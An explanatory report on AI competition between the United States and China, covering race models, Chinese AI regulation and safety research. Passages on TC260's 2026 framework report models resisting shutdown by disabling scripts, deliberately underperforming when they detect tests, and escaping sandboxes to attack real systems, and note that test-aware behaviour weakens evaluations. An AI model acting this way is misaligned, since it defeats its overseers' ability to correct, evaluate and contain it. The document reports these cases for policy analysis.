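The more worrying possibility for other governments is that China's leaders would race to build AGI but do not yet believe it is near. At a panel described in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*, a participant named Krejsa said that even a tenuous American lead would be "nearly intolerable" to someone in Xi's place, given what American laboratories say about transforming the economy. The panel largely left the point unanswered. The possibility is difficult to test because a government that cares only about adopting AI would behave much the same today as one that does not yet believe AGI is near.

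The adoption strategy could also disappoint. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds different answers about which country uses AI more, depending on the survey and criteria. In one survey from July 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. If wide use brought little growth, leaders might put more money into frontier AI or lose interest in AI altogether.

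A change in how the state allocates scarce chips would be the clearest sign that China had begun racing to build AGI. The Five-Year Plan commits the state only to feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. If the state built one and reserved it for a single developer's training runs while companies serving ordinary customers lacked chips, that decision would be hard to reconcile with the adoption view. A large cluster open to many users would be only weak evidence of a race.

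An AGI programme with a budget, a deadline and a responsible ministry would also be strong evidence that China is racing to build AGI. AI Plus has adoption targets and a coordinator, the National Development and Reform Commission, while the clause on general AI has neither. A secret programme would not appear in published plans, but it would need chips, electricity and senior researchers. Outsiders might notice if well-known scientists stopped publishing or moved to the same institution.

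Limits on releasing the best models would be harder to interpret. They could mean that Beijing had started to treat advanced AI as a decisive asset, but Arcesati points out that officials may simply want to stop technology from leaking abroad.

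## Does competition between the two countries make AI more dangerous?

Competition makes AI more dangerous when it leads developers to give up safety for speed. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out when this happens and when rivals would hold back instead. It is harder to show that American developers hurry because of rivalry with China, since they also compete with one another.

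### A model of a race

Much of the later research builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

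A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(ne). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety and the chance of disaster are both 1/2.

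The calculation changes if the teams know everyone's capability. A runner-up can overtake a leader whose lead is Δ by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Its payoff would be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, where s is again capped at 1. A leader that chose a higher safety level than this would lose the race.

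With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the lead Δ ranges from 0 to 1, but smaller leads are more likely, with a probability density of 2(1 − Δ). The risk at each lead is 1 − Δ, so the average risk is the integral of 2(1 − Δ)² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.

The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams and μ = 1. The middle row is for the case where each team knows only its own capability.

| What each team knows | Maximum enmity (e = 1) | Half as much (e = 1/2) |
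|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| Everyone's capability | 2/3 | 5/12 |

Halving enmity removes the risk completely when teams know no team's capability, not even their own, because a slightly better chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger. When they know every team's capability, the risk falls from 67 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues stress that information is dangerous, but in the right-hand column, where enmity is lower, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

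The number of teams matters too. With five teams and maximum enmity, the risk is 80 percent if they know nothing and 83 percent if they know everything. These percentages all follow from the chosen values of n, μ and e, so they are not estimates of the danger from real AI.

### Why a lead can buy safety

A common argument for keeping America ahead is that a larger lead allows more caution. In the formula s = Δ/e, the leader's safety level (s) equals its lead (Δ) divided by the enmity between competitors (e). At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, while one with a lead of 0.6 can maintain 0.6. Export controls that slow Chinese developers could therefore allow American developers to be more careful.

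But the leader's safety also depends on the runner-up's enmity, or how much it dreads losing. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If new controls widen the lead to 0.3 but raise enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.3. Chinese resentment of the controls makes this a real possibility, but nobody can measure the lead or enmity well enough to say whether it has happened.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives another reason to be careful about widening the gap. It models two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind usually gives up because it has little chance of winning. A state that is moderately behind and very hostile may deploy the technology before it fully understands it. If that state catches up, it becomes more cautious because it can get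 the same performance more safely. A close race can therefore be safer than one in which a very hostile state is moderately behind.

The two models disagree partly because the team with the higher score always wins in the 2013 model, so a losing team can never cause a disaster. The later model is more realistic in this respect, because real developers who trail the frontier can still release dangerous systems. Chinese developers are behind but can build capable models, and they might be in the dangerous middle position if their government came to see an American victory as intolerable.

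### When a small lead does not decide the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Each state has a performance k, equal to its capability minus its safety, and state i beats state j with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins about 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20.

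More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each cut to safety improves the chance of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether states should want to know each other's capabilities. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

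Accurate estimates of how far China lags in AI could make both sides hurry if a lead of a few months would give one country a lasting military advantage. If such a lead would bring only a few months of extra sales, the estimates would be more likely to calm people who wrongly think that China has caught up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. But it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so the mistaken belief that it was behind can explain only the start of the build-up. The case is also more about the number of missiles than the safety of a new technology.

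The atomic bomb is a closer comparison to AI. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the American government to delay so scientists could do more calculations. Colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained when they tested the bomb in 1945. The United States had hurried partly because it feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

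Most of these results assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine races in which the loser's precautions also matter, and find them more dangerous. Each state bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions, but its rival shares the benefit. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither state knows its capability, equilibrium safety can fall by half. AI fits this version well, since an accident in either country could harm the other.

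### Does safety always cost speed?

All of these models assume that developers must accept worse performance to get more safety. This is true of some precautions, such as delaying a release for more tests, but less true of others. An AI system that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, and better security keeps rivals from stealing a company's work.

Even successful safety research can encourage rivals to take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes how a partial improvement in safety may persuade two states to deploy a powerful system they would otherwise consider too dangerous, which can raise the total risk. This is less likely between very hostile states, because they would have deployed the system anyway.

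Slowing down AI development can lower or raise the total risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a delay helps because researchers learn more about safety before each new level of capability. In the baseline case, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But a delay also means living longer with systems that are already dangerous, so it could increase the total risk if nobody used the extra time to learn.

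### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, each state takes steps to protect itself, its rival sees those steps as a threat, and both end up less secure. American chip controls and China's push for chip self-reliance can look defensive to the government that adopts them and threatening to the other.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each state's security as its own AI capability minus a positive multiple of its rival's, with a larger multiple when the rivalry is stronger. In this model, a state that slows down alone loses security, so both states race and keep safety to a minimum. But this result follows almost directly from the equation, which includes capability but not the harm a disaster would do. A government that feared losing control of its own AI systems would have a reason to slow down even if its rival did not.

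Fudenberg and Koh include that fear in two models of rival companies, which they think might also describe competition between the United States and China. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change their speed at any time, and the danger grows as the leader's capability gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. If it is high, the racing equilibrium disappears and restraint can hold without an outside enforcer. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each company expects the other to do.

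In the equilibrium with restraint, the leading company eventually pauses, while the company that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. This is awkward for American policy because the United States would have to accept losing most of its lead.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines a race between two AI companies in which stopping is permanent. While both are still developing, each has a reason to continue if another month would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster in that month. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the percentage gain in profits equals the chance of disaster. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until there is a disaster. If each strongly doubts that the other is rational enough to stop, both always race. When each has moderate trust in the other's rationality,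 faster news can do harm because it encourages each company to wait for the other to stop first.

These results differ from the 2013 finding that information is dangerous because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot respond to each other. They can use information only to judge how much safety they must give up to win. Rivals who can respond may use it to check that the other is holding back, though this is harder when progress is hidden. Fudenberg and Koh find that a company has more to gain from secretly speeding up if it can build a large lead before its rival notices. American and Chinese developers have this opportunity because both can keep models internal for months.

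Rivals can also weaken the incentive to race by trading with each other or sharing the prize. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, show that a leader can sometimes share other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Both would keep the deal out of self-interest, but if the rewards for winning are high, it works only when the gap between them is within a certain range. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the 2013 model to study companies that promise to share extreme profits, which would make losing less bad. Countries could share profits in the same way, but a military advantage is much harder to share.

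### How people behave in a laboratory race

Few studies have tested whether real people act as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

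The results did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of a player choosing unsafely in the next round by roughly 80 percent. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

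The experiment somewhat supports the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness. It is weak evidence about governments, because the researchers found these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed. Another limitation is that the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

### China as an argument against limits

American companies and investors have often used China to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument through newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Lobbyists made a similar argument for a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. One said that a "fractured, state-by-state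 system" would slow the United States down in its race with China, according to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

U.S. officials also describe AI development as a race. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, points out that the Trump administration titled its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race". Trump has also responded to calls for limits on AI by citing China.

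These statements show that citing China is a useful argument in Washington, but not that competition with China causes developers to cut corners. A company that wants to avoid regulation for commercial reasons would have good reason to mention China anyway. The argument is also stronger against some rules than others. A law requiring four months of testing before release could use up more than half of the American lead, while a duty to report serious accidents would take almost no time.

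### Are American companies mostly racing each other?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and that the harm from a careless release often falls on people outside the company. Both problems can arise among companies in a single country.

Gan estimates how much commercial competition could raise the risk of catastrophe. In his baseline, three competing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. The companies hurry both because they are competing for commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. If Gan removes the competition for leadership first, that closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk. Averaged over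 both orders of removal, it closes 65 percent.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose the strength of the contest so that competing companies would spend half their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the average contribution of the contest falls to 44 percent. His model shows that three companies could race dangerously without any Chinese competitor, but it can't be used to estimate how much China adds to the danger, because it contains no countries.

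In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, how safely the leader acts depends on its lead over the runner-up. Chinese models have trailed by months, so an American leader's closest rival has usually been another American company. This suggests that if all rivals were equally hostile, Chinese developers would have had little effect on the leader's choices.

But rivals may differ in their enmity. By the same reasoning as before, each rival limits the leader's safety to the leader's lead over that rival divided by the rival's enmity, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose an American company is 0.1 behind the leader with an enmity of 0.2, while a Chinese company is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1. The American company limits the leader's safety to 0.5 and the Chinese company to 0.4. A rival that is further behind can therefore matter more if its enmity is high enough.

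Domestic competition probably explains more of the everyday haste, such as the pressure to release a model before a competitor does, than rivalry with China. The rivalry seems to matter more for whether American politicians are willing to impose limits on every company, which would be needed to end the domestic race. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, so a foreign rivalry that blocks such a rule could be very harmful even if it hardly affects any single company's decisions.

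A better test would be whether American companies shorten their safety testing more after a strong Chinese release, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Kimi K3, than after one from an American competitor.

There is less evidence about whether Chinese developers are rushing. They too compete fiercely with each other, and being behind has not always made them reckless. Z.ai, for example, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk.

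### Is "race" the wrong word?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the paper that much of Transformer's article is based on, calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" and fears it could become self-fulfilling. In earlier work on technology races, Han argues that people who believe in a race may feel obliged to cut corners on safety, whether or not the race is real.

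Other critics argue that there is nothing to win. The Lawfare article says that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge about AI spreads quickly through copying and distillation. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* compares the competition to a contest between platforms, in which several winners can coexist and wide adoption matters most. It adds that the lead on benchmarks changes monthly. That may be true among American companies, but Epoch AI's data don't show the lead passing back and forth between the two countries.

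Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions both China's strength and the value of being first. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he said it was an illusion that China was poised to overtake the United States, because China was still a fast follower. China's lag in 2026 is consistent with that description. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he uses the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan to argue that technological leadership depends less on inventing a technology than on spreading it through the economy.

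If Ding is right, a lead of a few months has little effect on national power, and governments have less reason to sacrifice safety for it. His argument is strongest for economic growth, because new technologies take years to raise it. It is weaker for hacking, because a government could use a better model against a rival as soon as the model was available to it.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces the Cold War comparison largely to officials and commentators who treat AI as a national security issue because it has both civilian and military uses. He and Heeks are right that this emphasis is a choice, but the security concern also has a basis in fact. Both countries' armed forces want AI, and the United States restricts chip sales partly for military reasons.

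The main reply to the critics is that the two governments are rivals whatever anyone calls their relationship. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A race can also be dangerous without a finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, which has neither a finish line nor a single winner, companies still race if they think the risk of disaster is low.

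This reply does not refute the critics' argument about rhetoric. In both the 2013 model and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, more enmity never reduces the risk and often increases it. Politicians who describe AI as a contest for world domination give the other side a reason to fear losing. Calmer language would not remove the military rivalry, but it might make each government less willing to risk an unsafe system to avoid coming second.

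## How does China regulate AI at home?

In China, companies must submit AI services for government review before offering them to the public, and officials mostly check content. Loss of control and help with biological weapons come up mainly in guidance that has no legal force of its own. That may be changing, because the authorities have begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents.

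### Law, standards and guidance

| Instrument | Date | Binding? | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Yes | Banned content, manipulated rankings, unfair pricing |
| Rules on "deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Yes | Deepfakes and fraud |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Yes | Banned content, discrimination, privacy, copyright |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Yes | Synthetic content that people take for real |
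| AI clause of the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Yes, but without new duties for developers | General support and oversight |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy guidance | Agents that exceed their authority |
| Measures on human-like services | July 2026 | Yes | Emotional dependence, harm to minors |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No | Nearly everything above, plus catastrophic risks |

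Compulsory national standards have codes starting with "GB", while recommended ones use "GB/T". But a recommended standard is hard to avoid if officials use it to decide whether a service may launch. In a state television interview, Wen Yuheng, a scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says companies don't have to follow TC260's newest framework, but regulators can measure them against it (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

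### What a company must do before it offers a chatbot

The process comes mainly from the 2022 algorithm rules and the 2023 measures on generative AI. TC260 set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024, and a recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company with its own model goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out whether the rules apply. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The full review is for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots.
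2. It checks its training data. It samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then read at least 4,000 random items, and 96 percent must be acceptable.
3. It tests the model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which covers 31 listed risks. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a separate set that it ought to answer.
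4. It sends its security assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the CAC, the internet regulator. Officials try out the model themselves before the national CAC decides.
5. It files its algorithm, explaining what the algorithm does and how. The 2022 rules allow ten working days after launch for this.
6. It labels what the model produces, takes complaints, and stops any illegal output that it finds. It must then correct the model, for example by retraining it, and report the problem.

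An app that only uses another company's approved model goes through a simpler registration. The review is legally a filing, but for a large public chatbot it works much like a licence. The CAC had listed 346 accepted generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

Eight of the 31 risks concern breaches of "core socialist values", starting with content that incites people to subvert state power. The others include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

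In the 2024 document, TC260 also asked developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these. The national standards that followed focus on current harms and leave out emerging frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

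### Rules for particular harms

The algorithm rules came before chatbots and deal mostly with feeds, rankings and prices. They let users turn off personalised recommendations and forbid companies from using algorithms to charge some customers unfairly. Their filing system later became part of the process for generative AI.

The labelling measures require both a mark that users can see or hear and a mark in the file's metadata that identifies the company that produced the content. Platforms have to check for the metadata mark and warn users when they find it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* notes that the 2024 draft introduced these duties for platforms, which an earlier watermarking standard had lacked. Labels help against fraud and rumours but don't prevent a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

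China's Cybersecurity Law, a national statute, includes a clause on AI, but the clause has had limited effect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes it as a policy signal that puts no new obligations on developers and does not address the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

The measures on human-like services, in force since 15 July 2026, target chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. They ban AI partners for minors but still encourage companion services in principle, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The CAC's December 2025 draft proposed reminding users after two hours of continuous use and having a human take over if a user mentioned suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of the rules.

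Most other evidence on enforcement concerns content. In June 2025 the CAC said that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products and removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal material. These are the regulator's own figures. The CAC names the services it accepts but not the ones it rejects, so outsiders can't tell how often models fail the review or why.

### Why there is no general AI law

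The State Council put an AI bill in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but by 2025 the plans suggested no hurry to pass one. China has instead added AI provisions to existing laws and issued rules for one kind of service at a time. These narrow rules are quicker to write and change, and they let the CAC act without settling how much to restrict the whole industry for safety. They also make a general law seem less urgent. Many Chinese experts think the country already has a fairly complete regulatory system, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

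Reluctance to burden a growing industry probably matters as well. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (September 2025) reports that the government had become much more cautious about AI rules than the academics debating them. It adds that the CAC had stopped rushing out binding rules and kept its influence through TC260's yearly framework. The CAC has since issued the measures on human-like services, but these too cover only one kind of product.

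The academics drafting proposals for an AI law have meanwhile paid more attention to catastrophic risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* covers new proposals from the two main groups. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined ten changes for the next version of their model law. One would require developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures, and another would extend these duties to agents. The group at the China University of Political Science and Law called for frontier safety standards, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Some scholars now contribute to both groups, so the drafts may converge.

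None of this commits the government, but Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which draws on Reuters.

### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the framework as evidence of how Chinese policy circles think about AI risks and as a possible preview of standards and regulations. Version 1.0 sorted risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. Version 2.0 added a third class for indirect effects on society, such as job losses, and version 3.0 keeps all three.

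China's AI Safety Governance Framework gives more weight to loss of control in its second version than in its first. Version 1.0 did not rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that did worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of test environments and attacked real systems to improve their scores. It doesn't name OpenAI, but the last example closely matches the attack on Hugging Face in July. The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models help to make better models, and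 that people may be unable to predict or control the pace and direction of progress.

The treatment of biological and chemical weapons has changed less clearly. Version 1.0 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain such weapons. Version 2.0 explained that training data contains the basic science, and that a model that can also search for documents might give terrorists enough to get around existing controls. In version 3.0, TC260 promises to study common rules for catastrophic risks and to act promptly against threats to human survival. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, says 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks that worry Americans, but its commentary does not describe any provision on biological weapons.

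Other official texts cover the subject unevenly. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, China's 2025 arms control white paper mentioned the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but no other AI-related risk from weapons of mass destruction. By September 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and risks from AI in biology.

Version 1.0 warned that flaws in an open base model would spread to products built on it. In version 2.0, TC260 paid more attention to deliberate abuse of open models. In version 3.0, it criticises both open and closed models. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and nobody can repair every copy. A closed model's safeguards are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit, and impossible for users to adjust. Both criticisms are fair, but including both also suits China's industry, because most leading Chinese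 developers publish their weights while the leading American companies sell closed models.

The newest version is the most practical, with appendices on grading risks and managing agents. OhmyNews reports that the first has five risk levels. Under the second, each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and the operator withdraws its credentials when it is retired.

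### What regulators said in September 2026

On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Two years earlier, the head of the CAC also talked about safety tests and emergency response, but his examples of misuse were leaked personal data, false information and stolen intellectual property.

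After version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework was released on 14 September, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said in a state media report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), that China urgently needed regular professional testing. The tests would look for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and check the strength of safety guardrails. Another official said that in the intended system, companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks.

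The guidance on agents is closest to becoming law. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planner and the industry ministry issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The authorities have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first of its kind in the world. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March, and its priorities for 2026 include agents and guardrails.

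Emergency planning has advanced more slowly. In September 2025, TC260 published a practice guide for classifying, grading and responding to AI incidents, but it does not explicitly cover frontier risks.

Chinese agencies can still react quickly to a concrete problem. When OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread through China early in 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. The national computer emergency team followed in mid-March, and the Ministry of State Security a week later. The standards committee TC260 soon drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software safely.

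### Does "safety" mean political control?

China's binding AI rules largely put political risks first. These risks top the list of those a chatbot must avoid, and a company can fail the review over them. The security services rank the dangers in the same way. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises an article by state security minister Chen Yixin that lists six AI risks. He put threats to political and ideological security first, then cyberattacks and leaks of secrets. He also included foreign technology monopolies, and TC260 similarly counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk in version 3.0 of its framework.

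The objection is much weaker when applied to the framework. It warns about models that fool their testers or disable a shutdown script, which a government that cared only about censorship would have little reason to do. Safety researchers in Britain and the United States have the same worries, and much of the evidence comes from American models. OhmyNews suggests that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while China fears technology escaping the order of state and society. That describes the difference in emphasis well, but version 3.0 plainly reflects both fears.

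It is unclear how much priority officials give to catastrophic risk. Late in 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could lead to loss of control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Wang Lihong's warning suggests that the events of 2026 have raised its priority. Still, the party has required tests for political content since 2023 but does not require any for loss of control.

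### Where content control and catastrophic-risk control part

Much of the system China uses to control content could also be used to reduce safety risks. The CAC knows which companies offer large models, sees their test results before launch, and can order them to fix or suspend a service. It could add questions about growing dangerous viruses to the test bank, or require models to refuse them, without a new institution or law.

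The pass marks would have to be higher for questions about weapons, however. A model that refuses 95 percent of forbidden questions may be good enough for censors, who can delete what gets through and punish the user. But if each attempt to get information about weapons independently had a 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

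Loss of control is even harder to fit into the system, because testing single answers reveals little about what an agent does over several hours. A model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested could pass every question. TC260 acknowledges in 3.0 that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations.

The review takes place before a public launch, so it can also miss dangers that arise earlier. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time, and a Chinese company could have a similar accident with a model that the CAC had never reviewed.

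Open weights create another gap, since the CAC can suspend a chatbot but cannot withdraw model files that people have already copied. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread. They want a permanent assessment centre and stricter treatment of capable models that malicious users could exploit. They do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but say a jump in capabilities could quickly change this.

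### What China could enforce

If Beijing promised other governments that Chinese chatbots would pass a test for biological misuse before launch, it could probably make domestic companies comply. The filing system already covers them, and a company that defied the CAC would risk losing its home market.

A promise about training or internal use would be much harder to keep with the present rules. The CAC would need to know about large training runs, inspect unreleased models, and decide what level of ability was too dangerous. Companies' own safety policies can't replace this oversight, because the state has no duty to enforce them. The party leadership could order inspections without waiting for a general AI law, but inspectors would still need effective tests.

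Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that a promise between leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through. China has more legal authority over its developers than technical capacity to evaluate their models. CAICT, the state think tank that tests models, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks, and it has usually published results without naming the models, so foreign governments would struggle to use those results to check whether a given Chinese developer had kept a promise.

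## What do Chinese researchers and companies do about catastrophic risk?

Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories do a good deal of technical research on catastrophic risk, but the companies that build China's frontier models publish few safety tests. The clearest cases of a company changing a release to make it safer came in the second half of 2026, when Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both changes concerned cyberattacks rather than biological weapons or loss of control.

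### Who does the research?

Much of what outsiders know about this field comes from Concordia AI, which keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous half-year, up from six a month in the seven months before that. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that the research has kept growing.

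The most common research subject in 2024 was alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Yang Yaodong of Peking University, for example, worked on using weaker models to correct stronger ones, which could help if AI systems become too capable for people to check directly. Other groups built tests, such as Tianjin University's OpenEval, which checks for signs of power-seeking in models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench, which includes questions on cyberattacks and biological harm. Interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a model, got much less attention.

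Concordia AI identified 11 key research groups, most of them at universities. One was ByteDance's Responsible AI team, though its researchers in the United States did the relevant work.

Shanghai AI Laboratory now accounts for about one in ten papers in the database. The state-backed lab has a safety programme but also builds the InternLM models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's AI safety working group. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries could recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI.

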